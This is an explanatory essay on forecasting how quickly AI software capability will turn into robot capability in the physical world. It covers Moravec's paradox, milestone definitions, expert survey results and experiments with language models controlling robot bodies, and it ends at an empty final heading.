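# Forecasting how quickly software-level AI capability converts into physical-world capability

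## The gap between thinking machines and moving machines

Conversion lag is the time between AI reaching a stated level on computer-based work and robots reaching a matching level on physical work. At the end of 2026, nobody knows how long it will be, because robots have not yet reached that level. General models (large language models that also take images and are built for many uses rather than for robots) write software and reason at an expert level, but no robot does ordinary manual work nearly as well as a person across the range of homes and workplaces where people do it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has pointed out that AI might therefore automate a large share of knowledge work before it reaches physical jobs. The economic effects would depend a good deal on how long that gap lasts.

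At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. But Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University writes in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that no robot can yet reliably carry a basket to the washing machine, sort the clothes, and later hang, fold and iron them. Laundry is less predictable than a running track. A shirt may be inside out or have a sleeve trapped under a towel, and lifting one corner moves the rest of it.

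Stairs and doors still cause trouble for humanoid robots. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (March 2026), a reporter asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, whether their flagship humanoids could manage any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," said Hurst, and Kuindersma did not think the problem was totally solved. Outsiders have trouble checking what robots can do because, while most people can try a chatbot, they see robots mainly in demonstration videos. Newman warns in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

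### Moravec's paradox

The gap is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who disputes the idea, traces it in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) to Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote there that it was fairly easy to get computers to reach "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but difficult or impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old.

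In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon University had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a person had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move the pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

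Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and over that time large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. We take these skills for granted because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and the brain is not well organised for it. People are not very good at it in absolute terms, although nothing else could match them before computers.

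A skill's age can't fully explain why it is hard for machines. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that basic communication is ancient too, yet computers pass information to one another far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds the condition that the skill must also have mattered a great deal to survival and reproduction, so that natural selection kept working on it. Communication meets this condition less well, because being good at it helps an animal little when the rest of its species is bad at it. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but reasoning is too new to meet the first.

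Erdil also tries to locate the brain's advantage. The human genome, at about 3 billion base pairs, holds under a gigabyte of information. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to record at one byte each. So genes cannot specify the connections, and evolution must have improved the brain's architecture and its way of learning instead. A person's learning up to age 30 takes 10^23 to 10^25 operations, assuming 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second over roughly one billion seconds. Leading AI systems already matched or exceeded that in 2024, and they trained on much more data than a person ever sees. Erdil reasons that if AI lacks neither computing power nor data, its shortfall must be in the algorithms. That last step is convincing for text but less convincing for robots, since nobody has a stock of robot experience comparable to the text on the internet.

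People tend to judge a task as hard when the best performers are far ahead of the median. One mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another, but natural selection has removed most of the variation in older abilities, which makes them look easy. Erdil's forecasting rule is therefore that the wider the gap between the median person and the best, at equal training time, the earlier AI should automate the task. In December 2024 Erdil predicted early automation for software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science, and late automation for car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Erdil left teachers and pharmacists out of the late group because their jobs, though mostly done in person, demand little dexterity. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies the same idea to the US labour market, using performance variance, data abundance, tacit knowledge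 and the gap in algorithmic efficiency as proxies for the paradox.

### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the results. The result would depend on which tasks were sampled. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is, and programmers solve them every day without anyone remarking on it. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and researchers make almost no progress on them and seldom discuss them. Researchers focus on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as football, which is easy for people but hard for robots, or searching the web, which is the reverse. Leaving out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both produces a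 negative correlation among the rest, even if none exists across tasks as a whole.

Narayanan doubts the evolutionary story as well. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in closed domains with fully specified rules, and reasoning in the open world may rest on the same old perceptual machinery that the paradox treats as separate. (The essay dates from January 2026, and its remark that expert-level reasoning in open-ended fields is "very much unsolved" predates that autumn's models. A forecaster should not lean on it now.)

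The sampling argument counts against the paradox as a law about all tasks, but less against the narrower claim that a forecaster needs. Someone who asks when robots will do the laundry has already chosen the task, and can observe the gap there without relying on a general correlation. But fifty years of difficulty do not show that a task will stay difficult, so the forecaster can't extrapolate from the gap. Narayanan's example is computer vision, which people used to cite as a case of the paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning on graphics chips sharply improved object recognition. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out.

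The two readings call for different forecasts. If Moravec and Erdil are right, manual work comes late, and a forecaster should start from a long lag and shorten it only on evidence that the algorithms for perception and movement have improved. If Narayanan is right, how hard people find a task does not predict when machines will manage it. A forecaster then has to rely on measured performance, use a wide spread of dates, and give some weight to a sudden jump. Narayanan would also separate a robot's ability from its adoption, which can be slow. Waymo started testing self-driving cars on public roads more than fifteen years ago, and factories took forty years to replace steam power with electricity.

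Another explanation is money. An article discussed in the robotics forum thread *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* attributes part of the gap to robotics having fewer researchers and less investment. One participant adds that anyone can do real software development on a $2,000 laptop, while experiments with a useful two-legged robot start at perhaps $100,000. To the extent that money is the cause, the lag should shrink as investment grows.

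None of these accounts yields a number of years, though Moravec tried to produce one by treating the problem largely as a shortage of computing power. Moravec estimated that matching the human retina would take a billion calculations a second, and matching the whole brain ten trillion. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so Moravec projected general-purpose robots able to clean bathrooms and cook meals by 2000–2010, robots that learn by 2010–2020, robots that rehearse their tasks in simulation by 2020–2030, and robots that reason by 2030–2040. Moravec conceded in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house, and that the small companies behind the early ones had failed for lack of customers. The computing power has since arrived. Erdil rates a single H100, a data-centre chip, as similar to the brain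 in raw processing. The bathroom-cleaning robot has not arrived, but machine reasoning, which Moravec expected robots to acquire last, already has.

### How a robot turns a decision into a movement

Robots work in a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, usually through camera images and joint angles and sometimes through the force on a gripper. A controller computes the next command, motors move the joints, and the sensors measure again. The control rate is the number of commands the controller issues per second, expressed in hertz (Hz).

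A robot turns an instruction in words into motor force through several layers, each of which turns a coarse command into finer ones. The table shows these layers for two robots. The end effector, in the second row, is the gripper or hand at the end of a robot arm.

| Layer | Arm putting a plate on a stove | Four-legged robot crossing a room |
|---|---|---|
| Task plan | Find the plate, grasp it, carry it, set it down | Go round the chair to the table |
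| Motion command | Shift the end effector a few centimetres, tilt it, close it | Walk forward at a given speed, turn left |
| Joint targets | An angle for each of seven joints | An angle for each of twelve joints |
| Motor torque | The twisting force at each joint | The twisting force at each joint |

A person or a general model can take over at any of these levels and leave the layers below to other software. Lower levels leave less time to think. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) put general models in charge of several robot bodies and estimated that keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 Hz, or one command every 12 milliseconds. With extended reasoning switched off, the models managed 0.2 to 0.4 Hz, or one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. An arm bolted to a bench can tolerate longer delays because it doesn't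 fall over between commands.

For this reason, engineers usually hand the fast layers to a policy, which is a program, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. They used to write such controllers by hand, with equations that treated a leg as a simplified pendulum. Now they mostly train walking policies by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries movements, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. It practices in a simulator, a program that calculates how bodies move and collide, where a simulated robot can fall a million times without damaging any hardware. But simulators get some things wrong, including friction, and a skill learned in simulation often works less well on the physical robot, a loss that roboticists call the simulation-to-real gap.

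Policies for hands and arms often learn from demonstrations instead. Many of these come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while the system records the robot's sensor readings and movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy made by further training a vision-and-language model on robot demonstrations.

Teleoperation also gives a rough way to tell whether a robot is limited by its hardware or its software. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human brain controls it remotely, and that people who blame the hardware are making excuses. If a person can do a job through a given machine, better software could in principle do it too, which is a strong reason to expect progress in software to carry over to physical work. This reasoning doesn't apply to jobs that a human operator can't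 do through the machine, and Newman calls current robot hands "a pale imitation" of human ones. Forecasters disagree about how much of the remaining gap is due to software and how much is due to hands.

### Two routes from software to the physical world

A general model can control a robot directly, or it can speed up the development of robots and their control policies. Either could shorten the lag between software capability and physical capability, but on different schedules.

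Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, describes direct control as a language model using a robot the way it already uses a calculator or a web browser, and argues mainly that this would let ability spread faster. Robot intelligence today mostly runs on the machine itself, with a model customised to each type of robot, so each deployment takes deliberate engineering work and ability spreads slowly. A general model runs in a data centre and isn't tuned to any particular body, so a robot with an internet connection would need only a software update that lets the model read its sensors and command its motors. When the essay came out on 7 September 2026, robots under direct control were still "far less performant" than dedicated systems, but by November general models had overtaken dedicated robot models on several benchmarks. Isola also lists delay (from slow thinking and from the internet connection)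 and doubtful reliability as remaining limits, and suspects both can be overcome.

The engineering route avoids the delay because it produces an ordinary fast policy. The Substack writer ameliakmichael suggests that a sufficiently capable model could build much more realistic simulators or invent better training methods. It could also recover usable training data from existing video, which shows what people's hands did but not what commands a robot would need to do the same. Anthropic's August 2025 experiment was far more modest, testing whether its model Claude could help beginners use a finished robot, not design a better one. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that employees with no robotics expertise got more done with an off-the-shelf robot dog, and did it faster, when they had Claude's help than when they had only the internet.

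Past progress in language models did little for robots. Robot developers have used small vision-and-language models to parse instructions and recognise objects, with 3 billion parameters in Physical Intelligence's π0 and 7 billion in Figure's Helix. The writer ameliakmichael argues that these small models were already good enough for the job, so stronger models from leading laboratories changed little. The same writer takes seriously the possibility that advanced robots need more real-world data, some of which can be collected only through slow work such as teleoperation. Coding agents are general models that repeatedly write code, run it, see the result and try again. They had not dramatically accelerated robotics when the essay appeared, which may be evidence for the pessimistic view that robots need more real-world data. Another possibility is that robot companies will reach human-level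 skill by scaling up their present methods, before general models make much difference.

The two routes can also combine. ameliakmichael thinks a general model will probably make higher-level decisions and call on a policy for moment-to-moment movement before any general model controls every joint itself. The general model could then do more whenever the policies improved, and its own improvements would make existing policies more useful. Extrapolating from the robotics industry's own data collection would miss this and could put the date too late.

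## Choosing the milestone to forecast

"Robots can do physical work" might mean that one robot has folded one shirt on video, or that laundries have stopped hiring people. Years could separate the two, and nobody can score a forecast if its author didn't say which one to look for. Most people who use the phrase have one of four milestones in mind:

1. Demonstration: a robot does the task once, without a person steering it.
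2. Reliability: a robot does the task nearly every time, in places where it has not worked before.
3. Cost: a robot does the task more cheaply than a paid worker.
4. Scale: enough of these robots exist to affect employment or output.

A demonstration is the weakest evidence. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities as of February 2026, describes a Physical Intelligence robot that opened a lockbox and a door with a key, about five times slower than a person. It turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its developers had trained it on those particular locks. The company didn't show it opening any others. The company has come closer to the reliability milestone in tidying bedrooms. Its π0.5 model, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied rooms in other homes, though it often failed on the first try.

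Robots don't have to pass the milestones in order. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed quality checks, but no robot can handle the full range of an ordinary family's laundry. Warehouse robots have also passed milestones out of order, because their owners can design the building around them. Since "robots do laundry commercially" is true of towels but not of clothes, a forecaster has to specify the range of tasks and places before asking about cost.

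Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a simple version of the cost calculation. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. That assumes it works as fast as a person. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long. At five times as long, the payback period grows to about seven months, before counting electricity, repairs and supervision. A robot that pays for itself in seven months would still be a good investment, so slowness alone need not delay the cost milestone.

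Reaching scale takes longer because each robot has to be built, whereas a program can be copied. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, assume that robots can already do most manual tasks and ask how quickly factories could produce them. A professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* makes the same point about American jobs: "If you want to make 7M jobs disappear, you need a lot of robots." Even Binder, who expects a very fast build-out, allows a few years for production to grow from near zero to tens of millions of robots.

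Small differences in wording can matter as much as the choice of milestone. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected someone to develop a "reliable and general household robot" by August 2032. But the estimate in Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale to the general public...* (2024), which concerns a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy, was July 2041. The narrower job got the later date, perhaps because the robot has to be on sale and parents won't accept many mistakes. (Only 18 people had forecast the nappy question, and 53 the household one, so the gap is a rough one.)

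### Measuring the conversion lag

A forecaster must pick a level of performance before measuring the conversion lag. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for any future technology: define the technology concretely, state what AI can do at the start, and estimate how long the technology will take from that point. One of its suggested starting points is an AI that could replace a remote worker while running on a single H100 chip.

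The milestones for computer-based work and physical work have to be set at the same level of capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel expected this around 2050, if it happens this century. Warehouse robots were already picking mixed goods with over 99% reliability in February 2026. Subtracting 2050 from 2026 gives a conversion lag of minus 24 years, which is absurd, because picking goods is one task and the panel's definition covers thousands. A matching physical milestone would be a robot that outdoes a 90th-percentile worker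 on 90% of the physical tasks in every manual occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Success rates on software and physical tasks are hard to compare because failures have different consequences. The evaluator METR reports the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. Physical Intelligence's robots are already near that threshold on laundry, folding T-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time and jeans 75% of the time. But a programmer can discard failed code and run the model again, while a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the damage. A forecaster should therefore say whether the rate applies to first attempts or allows retries, and whether a failure does any damage.

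Time limits vary even within one review. Rivière and Denain let a robot take ten times as long as a person to fold laundry, but only four times as long to assemble IKEA furniture. Each limit may be sensible for its task, since people can leave laundry to be folded while they are out, but the two limits will produce different lags. The choice of cost threshold also affects the lag. Suppose a forecaster measures from when AI does office work at five times the human cost to when robots do manual work for less than a person's wage. The result then includes the years it takes for robot labour to become five times cheaper, which have nothing to do with the difference between office work and manual work.

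Each milestone will also have its own lag, counted from the same start date. Someone planning for unemployment needs the lag to deployment at scale, whereas a robotics investor may care more about the lag to reliable operation.

### The AI Impacts survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, shows how much a forecast can depend on wording. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 when machines could do the same for every occupation, which they called full automation of labour. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

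Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation. The 10% dates were closer, at 2027 and 2037. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates ought to be close together. They have been far apart in every wave published so far:

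| Survey year | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

(The 2138 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away.)

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They suggest that people may picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks, or may have predicted adoption despite the instructions. The occupation group had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made full automation seem further off. Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

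It would be a mistake to use the 69 years between 2047 and 2116 as the researchers' estimate of the conversion lag, because physical work doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. When asked to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by scientists (77), healthcare practitioners (56), managers (49) and jobs in arts and media (39). Some healthcare is manual, but neither construction nor repair work made the top five.

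The form of the question mattered too. Researchers asked for the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave answers that averaged 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability at fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and combined the task and occupation answers into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski also found that the task date had been reported far more widely than the occupation date, so many readers have probably seen only the earlier one. The combined forecast fixes that, but it is little help to someone forecasting robots, who needs to keep tasks and occupations separate.

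The latest of these answers date from autumn 2023, and AI has since progressed faster than some of them predicted. The researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 22, and solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems in 27. But the mathematical advances came first. By August 2026, as Binder notes, AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems, while Rivière and Denain had found in February that construction robots mostly handled single steps such as bricklaying or demolition. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that researchers, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 its lead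 researcher, Katja Grace, described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, but they do not seem to have been published since.

### Why AGI forecasts don't settle the physical question

Early descriptions of general machine intelligence included physical work. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare and "grease a car." A later proposal, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person could do at a computer with an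 internet connection.

Many definitions of AGI now leave out physical work altogether. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores an AI on areas of cognition, each worth 10%. OpenAI's charter is vaguer, defining AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which could include physical work. Industries that depend heavily on physical labour account for more than a quarter of US GDP, according to an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts. If the true share is below half, software could in principle take over "most" of the work by value, and so meet OpenAI's definition, without robots.

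Forecasts can use similar labels for different milestones. The AI Impacts researchers called their every-task milestone "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that beats people at every cognitive task, which its forecasters expected by 2030. Someone who compares 2030 with AI Impacts' 2047 might conclude that experts have brought the date forward by 17 years, but part of the difference is that only the AI Impacts milestone includes manual work.

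Binder argues that the distinction hardly matters, because an AI that could do every remote job could also run a robot. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, so an AI that could do them all would need real-time control, spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects behave. Like Tedrake, Binder takes remote control as evidence that the hardware isn't the obstacle, since people have used remotely controlled machines to do work since the late 1940s.

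This argument depends on the word "every". An AI could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition while failing at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and those might be the ones that need fast control. The general models that Berman and colleagues tested could issue a command only every few seconds, which matters little in most office work but is far too slow to keep a legged robot upright. Even if Binder is right about ability, the argument covers only the early milestones, because somebody has to build the robots before they can affect employment.

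Second Thoughts defined AGI in a way that assumed "highly capable physical robots" would arrive no more than a few years after AI took on most knowledge work. When pressed, the author cited recent progress in robot software, the help AI could give to robotics research, and the surge in investment that would follow if success looked near, but admitted that this was "all handwaving". All three reasons are sensible, but none gives a number of years.

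### A checklist for forecast questions

The Second Thoughts prediction is also hard to score. The table compares it with a question written so that two people who disagree about robots could still agree on the result:

> Before 1 January 2031, will one model of robot fold a mixed basket of 20 clean garments to the resident's satisfaction in at least 90 of 100 homes where it has never worked? The robot may take up to ten times as long as the resident would, and nobody may operate it remotely. The result must come from a published test by an organisation independent of the maker. If no such test exists, the answer is no.

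| Check | "Highly capable physical robots" | The laundry question |
|---|---|---|
| Which milestone? | Could be any of the four | Reliability |
| Which tasks, and where? | Doesn't specify | 20 mixed garments, in unfamiliar homes |
| What success rate, and with how much help? | Doesn't specify | 90 homes out of 100, with no remote operator |
| What limits on time and cost? | Doesn't specify | Ten times the resident's time; no cost limit, because this is not a cost question |
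| When does the clock start and stop? | Starts at "most knowledge work", stops "a few years" later | Stops on 1 January 2031 |
| Who decides, and on what evidence? | Doesn't specify | An independent tester, in a published report |

The laundry question could be used to forecast the conversion lag if it also had a start date, such as the day an AI system first completes 90 out of 100 comparable computer tasks for clients it has never worked with, under the same limits on time and help.

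Many real questions fall somewhere in between. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks...* stood at 74% in July 2026, with 112 forecasters. Its title specifies a date, a price under $20,000, and learning from video. But a robot that learns to stack cups from a video has learned a new task, so the answer could depend on how many tasks the detailed rules require and how well the robot must do them.

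A precise milestone can also require an expensive test. If nobody pays for a test in 100 homes, the laundry question resolves to no even if the robots are good enough, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance of a test as well as the chance of success. A trial in 20 homes would be cheaper, but weaker robots would be more likely to pass. A robot that succeeds in 75% of homes has about a 9% chance of succeeding in at least 18 out of 20, and almost no chance of succeeding in at least 90 out of 100.

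## How the control interface changes what a language model can do

Testing a general model on a robot requires choosing a control interface, the level at which the model commands the machine. In July 2026 Anthropic published a good example of how to run such a test, a comparison of interfaces by Berman and colleagues. They had twelve general models, half of them Anthropic's, control several robot bodies. The scores depended as much on the body and the interface as on the model.

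The simplest bodies, all simulated, were a pendulum to balance upright, a hopping robot, and a pair of pinball flippers. Berman and colleagues invented the pinball game because pendulum and hopper problems are common in the text that models train on, so a model might have memorised the answers. The aim of the game is to keep a ball in the air, and small controlled bounces score better than hitting it as hard as possible. The other simulated bodies were a robot dog with 12 joints (the Unitree Go2), a humanoid with 29 (the Unitree G1), and a seven-joint arm fixed in a kitchen. The researchers also took a physical Go2 around their office.

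The models worked through four interfaces, though not every body had all four:

| Interface | What the model produces | What computes each movement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | One command at a time | The model |
| Programmatic control | A Python program that turns sensor readings into commands | The program |
| Reinforcement learning | A scoring rule, a network design and a training schedule | The policy that results from the training |
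| Policy control | Instructions to a ready-made policy, or corrections to its proposals | Mostly the ready-made policy |

When a language model controls a robot directly, the robot has to wait while the model computes what to do next. If the model instead writes a program or trains a policy to control the robot, that controller runs without waiting for the model, so even a slow model can produce a fast controller.

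"Direct" control also means different things for different robots. The model set the motor forces in the legged robots, but for the arm it specified how the gripper should move and turn, and other software worked out the joint movements. The arm results therefore come from a higher-level interface than the leg results.

### Legs

None of the models could issue commands at anywhere near the 83 Hz that a legged robot needs to stay upright in real time. With reasoning set high, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per command, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model chose each one. The direct-control scores for legs therefore show what the models could do if they were hundreds of times faster, and nobody could reproduce them on a physical robot. The arm can safely wait between commands, so the simulator kept running during its tests, and its scores already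 account for the models' delays.

Even with the pauses, no model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, whether by driving the motors, writing a program or training a policy. But newer models kept it upright for longer when it started on its feet.

The robot dog was easier. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, long enough to show the balance was stable. When Opus 4.6 drove the motors directly, it could keep the dog balanced but couldn't make it stand up. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote programs about as good as Claude's but were far worse at driving the motors directly, so changing the interface can change which model looks best.

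These successes were fragile. When the dog could start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. Only a few models achieved robust balance on their first attempt. Retries also explain much of the progress on the toy problems, where old and new models made similar first attempts but the newer ones learned more from failure. Progress that depends on retries is worth less on a physical robot, because a bad fall can damage it, whereas the simulator reset itself between attempts.

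In the reinforcement learning tests on legged robots, each model had a graphics chip and four hours to train a policy. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best ones. On the toy problems, nearly every model did worse by training a policy than by writing a program, probably because it had to design the scoring rule and the training run as well as solve the problem. The exception was the pinball game, where GPT-5.4 did poorly through the other interfaces but was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy. Training may matter more for bodies that are harder to control. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later set up a simulated humanoid football match in *Embodied First Exam*, and only trained policies won when the models had to rely on the robots' sensors.

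### The arm and its supervisor

The arm's tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated household jobs such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the objects' coordinates. Each model made 200 attempts, five at each of 40 tasks. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and the best model, Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 attempts.

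Most failed attempts made some progress, and newer models got further before failing. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but finished fewer tasks because it made more mistakes. A forecaster who ranked the two models by how often they grasped the right object would have wrongly expected Opus 4.6 to finish more tasks.

Berman and colleagues then paired each model with a vision-language-action model (VLA) called MolmoAct. The VLA proposed each movement, and the general model accepted, edited or replaced it. Every general model completed far more tasks this way than by direct control. But every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the general models rejected good proposals. *MolmoAct* (2025) reports a score of 86.6% on LIBERO for the VLA by itself. Mythos Preview rejected good proposals so often that it finished behind the older Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

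A supervisor that accepted every proposal would have matched MolmoAct's score, so a good score on these tasks is weak evidence of good judgement. To test judgement, Berman and colleagues made three new tasks in familiar scenes. MolmoAct failed all three when it worked alone. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted its proposals about as often as before, which suggests that they weren't distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer, but rejecting a bad movement is easier than finding a better one, and only Mythos Preview completed a substantial share of the new tasks.

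That is encouraging but limited evidence. Each model had only 36 attempts at the new tasks, and since MolmoAct couldn't do any of them, a supervisor couldn't have lowered its success rate by interfering. In practice, a robot would face both familiar and unfamiliar jobs. Suppose a supervisor lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points on familiar jobs and raises it by 20 on unfamiliar ones. It then improves the overall success rate only if more than a third of the jobs are unfamiliar, which is more likely in a home than on a packing line.

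The penalty on familiar tasks may already be disappearing. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, September 2026) reports that, on dexterous tasks it had been trained for, a VLA scored 61.6 out of 100 with GPT-6 Astra supervising it and 44.2 alone.

### Knowing where things are

To find out what limited the models, Berman and colleagues gave them extra information and measured which kinds helped. The most useful aid for the arm was a cursor, a small red X that the model could move around the gripper camera's image to learn what object was at that point and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). Every other model also improved a lot.

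Depth maps, which colour an image by distance, made little difference. Neither did overlays that labelled each object. These contain much the same information as the cursor provides, so the models seem to have lacked a precise answer about one place more than they lacked data. (A physical robot would need a depth sensor and recognition software to give those answers, and their errors might shrink the gain.)

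The models controlled the robot dog by setting the speed and direction of a ready-made walking policy, and they received images from a forward-facing camera. The eleven tasks included searching a room, getting through a maze, and returning to the start after the markers along the route had disappeared. A compass giving the robot's heading in degrees was the most reliable aid, improving every configuration that Berman and colleagues tried. A depth map slightly hurt the stronger models. A camera behind and above the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points out of 100 and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

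More reasoning mostly didn't improve performance. On the navigation tasks, Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 whether it used no reasoning, a large fixed reasoning budget or the highest adaptive setting. Mythos Preview was an exception, with scores from 40.2 to 54.1 depending on the setting, and GPT-5.4 controlled legs better when it reasoned for longer. On the toy problems, newer models did worse with a bigger reasoning budget, perhaps because they overcomplicated simple tasks. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that more reasoning will improve physical skill, especially as it also makes the robot slower.

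The newer models were better at interpreting images. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with written descriptions, older Claude models improved, which suggests that they had been reading the images badly. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, so they must have been using information in the images that the descriptions left out. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) found a similar weakness in an earlier set of models that wrote robot programs. Showing them raw images between attempts lowered their success rate, while describing in words what had changed raised it.

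Memory was a separate problem. Berman and colleagues deleted all but the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve as each arm task ran. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved, so the models were evidently acting on the last few steps and making little use of earlier ones. That is often enough for putting down a plate, since the current image shows most of what matters, but a robot that has to find its way back needs to remember places it can no longer see.

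In another test, the models had no camera and had to plan a whole route from a map of an L-shaped hallway. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, and the other models improved with more runs. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after twenty practice runs. They had learned a particular sequence of commands without learning to plan routes in general.

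The physical robot dog had the same trouble. Berman and colleagues asked various models to walk it once around the office corridors using its camera, and all of them failed, whatever software and extra help they had. Sometimes the robot walked past the opening where it should have turned, and sometimes the model treated a turn as complete before the robot had entered the next corridor, then turned it again. When the robot turned too far or not far enough, it usually ended up going back the way it had come. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast spotted the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door. These trials were informal and too few to give a failure rate.

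The two weaknesses should affect a forecast differently. Heading sensors are cheap and many robots already carry them, so a failure that a compass can fix shouldn't add years to the conversion lag. The failure on the office loop is more worrying because none of the aids fixed it, but that evidence is getting old. Isola wrote in September that newer models were starting to overcome the old objection that language models lack spatial intelligence, and the Galbot Team found that GPT-6 Astra successfully followed 92% of written route instructions in a navigation benchmark.

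### What a robot score measures

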